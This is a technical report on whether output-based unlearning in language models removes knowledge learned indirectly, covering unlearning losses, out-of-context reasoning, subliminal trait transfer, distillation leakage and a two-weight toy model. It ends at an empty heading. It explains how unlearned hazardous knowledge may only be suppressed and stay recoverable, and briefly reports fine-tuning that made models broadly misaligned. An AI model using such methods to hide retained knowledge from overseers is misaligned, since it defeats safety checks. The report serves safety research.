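# Does output-based unlearning remove knowledge that a model learned indirectly?

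## What output-based unlearning is and what counts as indirectly learned knowledge

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses a particular part of what it learned and keeps the rest. This report is about large language models, which take in a text and return a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). They compute these probabilities using adjustable numbers called weights, of which a model can have many billions. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next across a huge body of text. Developers don't write facts into the model one by one, so it has no entry for a given person or poison that they could delete. To remove something, they must either train the model again without the relevant text, which is very expensive, or adjust the existing weights.

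Most of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law and copyright disputes. European rules give people a right to have their personal data erased. Safety is another motive. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), for instance, uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for knowledge useful to someone planning an attack.

Unlearning methods usually start from a forget set of examples whose content the model should lose and a retain set of examples whose content it should keep. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, created a clean version of the problem by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained two small language models on this material until the models could answer most of the questions. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set covers the rest. One question asks what genre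 Carmen Montenegro writes in (historical fiction). If Montenegro is in the forget set, the unlearned model should no longer favour that answer over "romance", but it should still answer questions about the authors in the retain set, real writers and the Eiffel Tower.

Unlearning is usually judged against an oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the material to be forgotten. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) defines the strict form of this standard. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full training data, $D_F$ the forget set and $D_R$ the retain set. An unlearning procedure $U$ is exact if $U(A(D), D_F)$ has the same distribution as $A(D_R)$. The definition compares distributions because training runs with different random seeds produce different weights.

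An oracle is easy to train when the whole dataset covers 200 invented authors, but most people lack the resources to train one for a model trained on much of the web. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, add that nobody can reliably find every relevant passage in such a corpus. An oracle also still answers questions about the forget set. When Yuan and colleagues questioned TOFU's version of the oracle about authors absent from its training data, GPT-4o judged 74% of the answers to be hallucinations. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that a retrained model can also answer some forget-set items correctly because it generalizes from the remaining data. This matters for indirectly learned knowledge because, if the hints behind a fact stay in the retain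 set, the oracle may well have learned the fact too.

### The losses

Output-based unlearning is further training whose loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, depends only on the model's output probabilities or answers. This training can change weights in every layer, because it passes the error signal back from the output through the whole network. But two sets of weights that give the same probabilities on the training examples get the same loss, even if their internal computations differ.

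In what follows, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model with those weights gives to $y$ after $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set written beneath it. Ordinary training minimizes $-\log p_\theta(y|x)$, which is zero when the model gives $y$ a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

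Gradient ascent turns this round on the forget set:

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\log p_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

Minimizing the log-probability of the forget-set answers makes them improbable, but the logarithm has no lower bound. Using a simple linear classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that each training step stays about as large even after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer. The weights keep changing, and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject. Georgiev and colleagues describe the same defect as a missing target, because the loss on a forgotten example should rise only to the value an oracle would have, which is unknown and differs between examples.

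Gradient difference adds a counterweight, namely ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta) = L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_R}\left[-\log p_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

Nearly every later method includes a retain term of this kind. A common alternative keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, where $i$ runs over the tokens. The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise.

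Negative preference optimization (NPO), the proposal of Zhang and colleagues, slows gradient ascent down as it succeeds:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the answer's probability under the original model, which is held fixed, so $r$ is the share of that probability that remains. $\beta$ is a positive constant that the experimenter chooses. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. As $r$ falls, the multiplier falls towards zero, so the example has less and less effect on the model. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the method is nearly the same as gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that NPO moves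 towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, and they report the first reasonable results on forgetting half of the TOFU authors.

Training to refuse replaces the answer instead of attacking it. Each forget-set question gets a new answer $\tilde{y}$, drawn from a list $D_{\text{IDK}}$ of about a hundred variants of "I don't know", and the model learns it in the ordinary way:

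$$L_{\text{IDK}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F,\ \tilde{y}\in D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(\tilde{y}|x)\right].$$

The old answer does not appear in this formula. As a result, Yuan and colleagues observed, refusal training had little effect on the probability of the original answers. They measure that probability token by token, each time giving the model the correct beginning of the answer. Refusal training does not train the model on those contexts, so it changes how the model starts its reply but barely changes how it continues a correct one.

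Maximum-entropy unlearning aims at ignorance. With $P_t$ the model's distribution over the $t$-th token and $\mathcal{U}$ the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary the probability $1/K$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ME}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,\mathcal{U})\right].$$

In Yuan and colleagues' version, the sum runs over the tokens of both the question and the answer, and $T$ counts both. The KL term equals $\log K$ minus the entropy $H(P_t) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, so the loss is lowest when the model gives every token equal probability. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) notes that pushing one token's probability down, as gradient ascent does, need not raise the entropy, because the probability can concentrate on another token instead. The maximum-entropy loss also has a lower bound,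 unlike the gradient ascent loss. When Yuan and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people, accuracy on an unrelated trivia test fell from 51% to 49% with maximum entropy and to 7% with gradient ascent, both with a retain term. However, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that maximum entropy with a retain term brought accuracy on the WMDP questions near to chance but also substantially damaged general knowledge.

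Oracle matching, finally, supplies the missing target by copying it. If someone has an oracle with output probabilities $p_{\text{oracle}}$, the model can train towards them directly:

$$L_{\text{OM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F\cup D_R}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\right)\right].$$

Training a model to match an oracle's outputs is not a practical unlearning method, because anyone who has an oracle could simply use it. (Georgiev and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting the oracle's outputs instead of training an oracle.) But it is very useful as an experiment, because no loss on outputs can do better than perfect agreement with the oracle. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, drove a loss of this kind close to zero on small models, so their experiments show the limiting case of output-based unlearning.

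The older losses are still in use. *Replay What Matters* (2026) uses gradient difference, refusal training and NPO as baselines.

*The WMDP Benchmark* introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a representation-based method that contrasts with the losses above. Its loss is computed from activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, rather than from the model's answers. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer, $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ those of the original model, $u$ a random direction fixed in advance, and $c$ and $\alpha$ constants. RMU minimizes $\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F}\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_R}\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\|^2$. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text ($D_F$) toward one large, meaningless vector that later layers cannot process, and the second keeps the activations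 on harmless text ($D_R$) close to their original values. In practice, updating only the chosen layer and the two before it is enough.

### Knowledge that no training example states

Indirectly learned knowledge is knowledge that a model can use even though no training example states it outright. A paraphrase counts as stating it, so a fact that appears only once, in unusual words, still counts as directly learned. "Indirect" has no settled technical meaning in this literature, so this report provisionally divides indirect learning into the routes below.

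One way a model can learn a fact indirectly is by inferring it from scattered hints. For example, a cousin never writes where she has moved to, but she complains in one letter about steep tram rides, mentions in another that people grill sardines in the streets every June, and says in a third that her clock runs an hour behind Madrid. Someone who read all three letters could infer that she almost certainly lives in Lisbon, though no single letter would be enough.

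Deriving a fact from other known facts takes fewer pieces of information, each of them a plain statement. If a family record lists Anna as Ben's mother and Ben as Clara's father, then Anna is Clara's grandmother, even if nobody wrote that down.

A model can learn something indirectly from correlations, without any reasoning. Someone who sorts mail for twenty years learns to guess a region from a surname, even though no envelope lists which names are common where. A language model likewise learns whatever tends to occur alongside the things it learns to predict.

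Finally, a model can learn indirectly from another model's output probabilities. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the full list of probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. The probabilities of the tokens that the teacher did not choose carry information that the chosen token lacks, such as which other tokens were almost as likely.

Two definitions that Triantafillou and colleagues take over from earlier work make the contrast between direct and indirect signal more exact. For a training example $i$ with input $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$, the memorization score is the probability that a model trained on all the data answers $x_i$ correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained on everything except $i$. The cross-influence of $i$ on another example $j$ is the same difference measured on $j$:

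$$\mathrm{xinf}(i,j) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_j)=y_j] - \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}[f(x_j)=y_j],$$

where $f$ is a model drawn from the training procedure. The definition is for pairs of training examples, but nothing stops one from computing the difference for a question that was never in the data. For an indirectly learned fact, such effects from other examples are all there is. They are easy to underrate. If ten hints each point to Lisbon and any six would do, removing one changes nothing, so every single cross-influence is about zero while the model remains quite sure of the answer.

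Nothing in TOFU is indirect in this sense, because TOFU states each fact about an author in an explicit question and answer so that the fact's source is known. No published experiment seems to have taught a model a fact through indirect evidence alone and then tried to unlearn it. It is also unclear how one would begin, because there is no document stating the fact to put in the forget set. One could collect all the hints. More likely, one would write the fact out as a question and answer and apply one of the losses above to that, so the first training example to state the fact would be the one meant to remove it.

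### The assumption under test

Many people assume that this kind of unlearning also removes knowledge the model built from indirect evidence. They reason that a fact with little direct training signal is weakly stored, so a few unlearning steps erase it.

There is a reasonable case for this assumption. Each time a model trains on a sentence, the probability of its words rises, so after a thousand repetitions the stated answer is far more probable than any other. A fact that no example states gets no such direct training, so its answer probably leads by a narrow margin, and a little unlearning is enough to make another answer more probable. A little unlearning also does little damage, since most of the damage comes from unlearning that is long and aggressive. If the assumption is right, there is no need to find the training examples that hint at the fact.

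Little published work supports this idea. Maini and colleagues come closest when they write that one should be optimistic about unlearning people who appear only a few times in the training data. But they have in mind a private individual with one Wikipedia article, which is rare direct mention, not indirect learning. Their own experiments give little support for this optimism, because even with the smallest forget set, of two authors, a statistical test could still tell every unlearned model from the oracle. The experiments don't refute the idea either, because the models had trained five times on 20 explicit questions about each author, which is not weak exposure. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tracked which words of a question a model relied on, and found that unlearning disturbed this reliance most for recent news.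 They made a related guess, that the model's memory of recent events is shallower, but did not test it.

The assumption also combines three claims: that weak direct training signal means weak storage, that weak storage means a short round of unlearning will change the answer, and that a changed answer means the fact is gone. The first claim is doubtful if the model stores the fact in a latent feature, an internal quantity that carries information several outputs can use. All of those outputs help to train the feature, but the readout, the weights that turn the feature into one particular answer, gets little training. A model might firmly store the fact that a cousin lives in Portugal, because it helps to predict her holidays, groceries and time zone, yet be unreliable when asked for her city. A short round of unlearning might then disrupt the readout for her city and leave the stored fact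 intact.

### Removal, suppression and how to tell them apart

Unlearning can have either of two goals, though Triantafillou and colleagues would use the term for only one of them. The first is to remove the influence of certain data, which means producing the model that training without those examples would have produced, even if that model still learns the same facts from other data. The second is to remove a piece of knowledge, so that the model can no longer use it, wherever it came from.

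A method may also achieve neither goal and only hide the fact. Suppression stops a model from expressing knowledge, while removal leaves nothing in the weights from which anyone could recover it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies unlearning methods by which of these they are intended to achieve. It lists gradient ascent and NPO under removal because they try to reverse training. It lists refusal training under suppression, along with RMU, even though RMU acts on the model's activations. A method's intended goal is not evidence that it achieves it, and *SoK* states that no theory guarantees, and no direct experimental evidence shows, that gradient ascent removes anything. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) states that learning a new reply through refusal training does not eliminate the old knowledge, which remains in the weights.

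Researchers check for the difference in three ways. They can question the unlearned model, in the original wording or a different one, and see whether it still gives the right answer or assigns it an unusually high probability. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the right answer from the model's activations, which may succeed even when the model refuses to answer or answers wrongly. Or they can run a relearning test, in which they briefly train the model further after unlearning and compare how fast it regains the knowledge with how fast an oracle first learns it.

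## How models come to know things their training data never states

If indirect evidence affects a model only weakly, a model trained only on hints should rarely be able to state the fact they point to. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. They call the ability to infer such a fact inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model has to combine many training examples, and out-of-context because none of those examples is in the prompt when the model answers.

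### A city known only by its distances

The researchers chose five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and replaced each name with the word "City" and a random five-digit number. In their main example, Paris is City 50337. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that already had a good deal of geographical knowledge, to answer questions about the distance and direction from each labelled city to well-known places. One training example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The well-known places were all at least 2,000 km away, because a few short distances would have made the cities too easy to identify. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorized figures. The model trained once on each of the 5,045 examples per label.

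No example names the city or its country. A single distance only places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Locating it takes distances from several places, so the model could learn which city it was only by combining examples.

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning ten times with different labels, wordings and orderings, then questioned the models without letting them reason in writing. The models correctly named the city a label stood for 56% of the time on average. They also gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The food question takes two steps, from the label to the country and from the country to the dish, and the fine-tuning examples mention neither. To rule out models that answer "Paris" to everything, the researchers asked the same questions about other labels, and the models consistently did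 better when the label matched the answer.

The fine-tuned models probably worked out the city during training, rather than recalling the distances and working it out only when asked. When the researchers put up to 200 examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, again without written reasoning, the model essentially failed. One plausible explanation is that GPT-3.5 already had an internal representation of Paris, connected to French food and to rough distances from other cities, and that fine-tuning only had to link the new label to it. All 5,045 examples would then have trained that one link, even though none of them stated that the city was Paris.

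Four other tasks varied what the model had to infer.

| Task | Training examples | Hidden information | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but a consistent lean towards the true bias |
| Functions | One input and output at a time, for 19 functions with random names | Each function's definition | Correct definitions for most of the simple functions, trouble with more complex ones |
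| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two functions without names | Which two of five functions produced them | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% average probability on the correct value |

The coin task comes closest to producing the faint knowledge expected under the assumption. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so each example carries almost no information. The models' answers were not very accurate and showed little of what the models had learned. But models trained on the 80% coin gave the 80% answer a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. From these probabilities alone, the researchers could identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

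Being able to use hidden information is also different from being able to state it. A co-author later checked informally whether models that accurately computed a function on inputs outside the training range were also good at writing down its definition, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. A wrong answer to one kind of question is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to answer another kind.

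GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them, which suggests, but can't prove, that the ability to infer unstated facts improves as models advance. The team thought in 2024 that the models of the day were unlikely to do this in situations that matter for safety, where the inference would be much more complex, but those models are now several generations old.

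Later work found that narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's general behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites two such results by Betley and colleagues. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, behaving harmfully on unrelated subjects too. Models fine-tuned on outdated bird names sometimes answered as if they were from an earlier century. In both cases, a reader could at least see some connection between the training examples and the new behaviour.

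### Traits that pass through number sequences

Subliminal learning doesn't need even that connection. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They threw away any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student", which started as the same model, on the rest. According to Gisler, He and Qiu's *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the student then picked the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

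The size of the effect varies widely between animals. Gisler and colleagues had teachers paraphrase ordinary sentences instead of producing numbers, and discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher did, and the equivalent gain for eagles was 11.1 points. Elephants and wolves gained less than 3 points each, and the gain for owls was not statistically significant. The effect was hardly weaker when the sentences were hostile to the animal. When the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about them, its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

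van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found an even wider spread. A student built on the Qwen model named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, against 0.06% after training on numbers from a neutral one. But training on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen students less likely to name those animals, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait. A simple classifier that tried to tell trait-carrying number sequences from neutral ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Whatever the students were picking up, each sequence contained very little of it.

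The effect depends heavily on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, restate a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that explains why: one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The argument is short if the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, $\theta_0+\delta$ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait, and $J(x)$ the matrix that describes how the outputs on input $x$ change when the weights move slightly away from $\theta_0$. For a small $\delta$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J(x)\delta$. The student's first step, with step size $\eta$, is then

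$$\Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta^\top\Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, and it moves closer unless the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs. The argument requires both models to start from the same weights, because otherwise the difference between their outputs would not be $J(x)\delta$.

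The theorem covers a single small step and a teacher whose weights have changed, but in most of the animal experiments only the teacher's instructions differ. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) shows that such an instruction acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. The same vector would represent something else in another model, which would explain why traits rarely pass between different models. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, did find weak transfer between different base models.

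In June 2026 Nief and colleagues claimed that the whole effect is an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds on:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the update can change the matrix, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Using 10,000 examples per trait, Nief and colleagues found little transfer at the lowest ranks, the most at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), and none when they trained all the weights.

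Feng and colleagues replied that the peak came from using the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared. Transfer was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily up to rank 256. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not work as well as adding new examples. Higher-rank students that went through 10,000 examples 40 times still showed weaker transfer than those that went through 25,800 examples twice.

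Other work also contradicts the claim that subliminal learning requires LoRA, although LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a trait transfers under full fine-tuning when researchers plant it in the teacher's activations instead of its instructions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) finds that the effect in Qwen3-VL, a model that also handles images, declines only slightly as LoRA rank rises from 8 to 256.

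The other main finding of Nief and colleagues is that a student's preference can appear in almost every answer under one system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and vanish when one line of that prompt changes. They fine-tuned students on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students named the wolf in 97.9% of answers with the same system prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with one that introduced the model as Qwen. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Feng and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing, so their results don't bear on this finding.

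### Leakage through a teacher's probabilities

In most of these experiments the student sees only the tokens that the teacher picked. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities can pick up specific facts as well as traits. Lee and colleagues gave an example when discussing their paper *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Company X has data centres in two places, Y and Z, and a developer wants a new model not to know about Y. The developer removes every sentence that mentions the data centre in Y, which leaves a harmless sentence saying that company X's data centre is in Z. A teacher that knows about both places then supplies the probabilities for distillation.

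Suppose that, just before the last word of that sentence, the teacher gives a probability of 0.50 to Z, 0.45 to Y and 0.05 to everything else. (The numbers are only for illustration.) A student that trains on the text alone minimizes $-\log p(Z)$, which pushes Z towards 1 and everything else, including Y, towards 0. A student that trains on the teacher's probabilities $q$ minimizes

$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i,$$

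which is lowest when $p_i = q_i$ for every token. If training succeeds, this student also gives Y a probability of 0.45, although Y appears nowhere in its training text. A filter that reads the sentences can't catch this, and neither can one that checks only the teacher's top choice, because the top choice is Z.

Lee and colleagues also tried filtering in a preliminary experiment on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for training small models. They removed the forget set from the distillation data, but the student still performed well on those stories. They suspect that the forget and retain sets were so alike that the teacher's predictions on the retained stories were enough to pass the ability on. Filtering worked when they repeated the experiment with two sets that had very little in common, one of which was text in another language. They reported these results informally and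 without figures, so the results are only weak evidence that leakage depends on how similar the two sets are. Because of this possible leakage, Lee and colleagues change the teacher's predictions before distilling when they use distillation to make unlearning last.

*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) provides firmer evidence. They gave points on a plane random labels from 1 to 3, so that there was no pattern to learn, and trained a small network, the teacher, to memorize them all. They then trained a second network, the student, on 60% of the points and tested it on the other 40%. When trained on the correct labels alone, the student scored about 30%, no better than chance. When trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same points, it scored about 50%, even though its training data contained neither the test points nor their labels.

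In other settings the student recovered all the held-out information. One teacher was a small network, built like a language model, that had memorized 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round at 113) without learning the rule. The student trained on some of these sums, and as that share grew, its accuracy on the rest reached 100%. It did as badly as the teacher on sums outside the teacher's own training data, so it had evidently learned what the teacher had memorized and not the rule of addition.

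Each set of probabilities from a linear teacher gives the student equations that the teacher's weights must satisfy. Once there are enough independent equations, only one teacher fits them, so the student can reproduce all the teacher's answers, including those to questions it has never seen.

How much leaks depends on the temperature $\tau$. The teacher turns its raw scores $z_k$ into probabilities by the formula

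$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

A high temperature raises the probability of unlikely answers. In the arithmetic experiment, the held-out sums leaked at $\tau=10$, but at $\tau=0.1$ the probabilities were so close to plain labels that the student's performance no longer depended on the teacher.

### When the knowledge is firm and when it is fragile

Models can store knowledge firmly even when the direct training signal for it is weak. There was no direct signal for the identity of City 50337 or for the held-out sums, yet the models named the city more than half the time and got every sum right. There was also none for the mixture of functions, which the models could barely identify, so the amount of direct signal does not distinguish firm knowledge from fragile knowledge.

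Knowledge tends to be more robust when many different examples give evidence about the same hidden quantity, and probably also when the model already has a concept that fits, as GPT-3.5 had for Paris. It seems more fragile when the hidden structure is complicated, when it has no name, or when the question's context is unlike the training examples. An average can hide some of this fragility. At 56%, the model could be moderately confident about every city, or nearly certain about some and ignorant about others.

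The results on subliminal learning need more caution, because they concern traits rather than facts. A love of owls can act as the same push on the model's activations whatever the conversation is about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that instructions which a single vector could not approximate did not transfer. A model that knows company X's data centre is in Y should answer "Y" when asked about that data centre, but not when asked about anyone else's, so a push towards "Y" on every question would not amount to knowing the fact.

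Traits also transfer imprecisely. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's outputs changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours or 30 cities. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, training on the outputs of a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". An error this small matters little for a favourite colour, but if the question is where a data centre is, a nearby town is a wrong answer.

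The distinction between the two is not absolute, however. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that student models can pick up capabilities a teacher model has learned by training on the teacher's unrelated outputs. On a task involving counts from 0 to 10, the best student reached 59.8% accuracy. It also got 11.1% right for counts from 11 to 15, which the teacher's training had left out, compared with 0.1% for the original model. A steering vector optimized for the same task scored 0.0% on those higher counts, so the student had learned something that adding one fixed vector could not reproduce.

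## What theory predicts when only the outputs are trained

When a model has had little direct training on a fact, the readout for that fact is probably weak, but the latent feature behind it may be strong. Output-based unlearning can lower the answer's probability by changing either one, and gradient descent determines how much each changes. The two-weight model below illustrates this, but it is not a finding about real models.

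### An example with two weights

In the example of the cousin whose letters hint that she lives in Lisbon, let $m$ be a latent feature that measures how strongly the model represents her as living there. Suppose the model uses $m$ to answer two questions. When asked for her city, it gives "Lisbon" the score $s_1 = u\,m$, where $u$ is the readout for that question. When asked which river flows past her city, it gives "Tagus" the score $s_2 = 1.5\,m$. A higher score means a higher probability. The forget set contains only the city question, so unlearning lowers $s_1$ by gradient descent and never trains on $s_2$.

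The slope of $s_1$ is $m$ with respect to $u$ and $u$ with respect to $m$. With a step size of 0.1, each step simultaneously subtracts $0.1m$ from $u$ and $0.1u$ from $m$. The readout is weak in case A ($u=0.5$, $m=2$), and the feature is weak in case B ($u=2$, $m=0.5$).

| Step | A: $u$ | A: $m$ | A: $s_1$ | A: $s_2$ | B: $u$ | B: $m$ | B: $s_1$ | B: $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
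| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.95 | 0.59 | 2.93 | 1.95 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.92 | 0.20 | 2.88 | 1.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.09 | 1.91 | −0.17 | 2.86 | 1.91 | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.13 |

The score for "Lisbon" falls from 1.0 to about −0.17 in both cases and matches at every step, so asking for the city would not distinguish them. In case A the feature has barely changed, and the model still gives "Tagus" a score of 2.86. In case B the feature has fallen to about −0.09, and the score for "Tagus" has fallen with it.

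The smaller weight changes faster because its step is proportional to the larger one. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, this holds for any loss $\ell(s_1)$ that depends only on the direct answer:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\ell'(s_1)\,m, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = -\ell'(s_1)\,u,$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(u^2-m^2\right) = -2\,\ell'(s_1)\,um + 2\,\ell'(s_1)\,um = 0.$$

So $u^2-m^2$ stays at its starting value, which is −3.75 in case A. When $u$ reaches zero, $m$ must equal $\sqrt{3.75}$, or about 1.94, whichever output loss the developer chose. In case B the difference is +3.75, so $m$ reaches zero while $u$ is still 1.94. (Real steps are not infinitely small. With steps of 0.1, the difference shrinks by 1% each time.)

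Unlearning for longer doesn't help in case A. Once $u$ is negative, subtracting $0.1u$ makes $m$ larger, so a fourth step would strengthen the feature again. If the two weights start equal, they shrink together, and the direct score falls in proportion to the square of the indirect score. When $s_1$ has fallen to 1% of its starting value, $s_2$ is still at 10% of its own.

In this example, the assumption therefore holds when the latent feature is weak, but not when only its direct readout is weak. Having little direct training makes $u$ small, but gives no reason to expect $m$ to be small.

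### Which case fits indirectly learned knowledge

The same law applies to ordinary training, so it gives some idea of how the weights reach their sizes in the first place. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) credits Du and colleagues (2018) with the general result for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. If training starts with all the weights near zero, the layers end up about equally large. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) gives a finer version, in which each hidden unit's incoming weights balance all of its outgoing weights together. In the terms of the example, if the feature also has readouts $v_1, v_2, \dots$ for other questions, ordinary training from near zero leads to

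$$m^2 \approx u^2 + \sum_i v_i^2.$$

Later unlearning that trains only the direct answer keeps $m^2-u^2$ constant, so when $u$ reaches zero, $m$ is still about $\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$. The feature keeps all the strength it gained from its other uses. A fact that a model learned entirely through other questions would then probably not be easy to remove, because $u$ is small and the other readouts are not.

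The opposite arrangement is also plausible, and City 50337 may be an example. Fine-tuning probably added a link from the label to Paris. Every answer about the label depends on this link, so it has the role of $m$, and it may be small compared with GPT-3.5's existing readouts from Paris to France and to French food. If so, unlearning the city's name could remove the link, and the model could then no longer connect the label to the country or the food. The balance between layers doesn't apply here because fine-tuning does not start from weights near zero.

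One theoretical result is more favourable to gradient ascent. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, gradient ascent on a single example can undo that example's influence if the step has the right size. But the method changes only the first layer, where the network forms its features, so the change cannot end up in the readout. The guarantee also covers the influence of only one training example, whereas ten hints can together support a fact that none of them supports alone.

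### What the example leaves out

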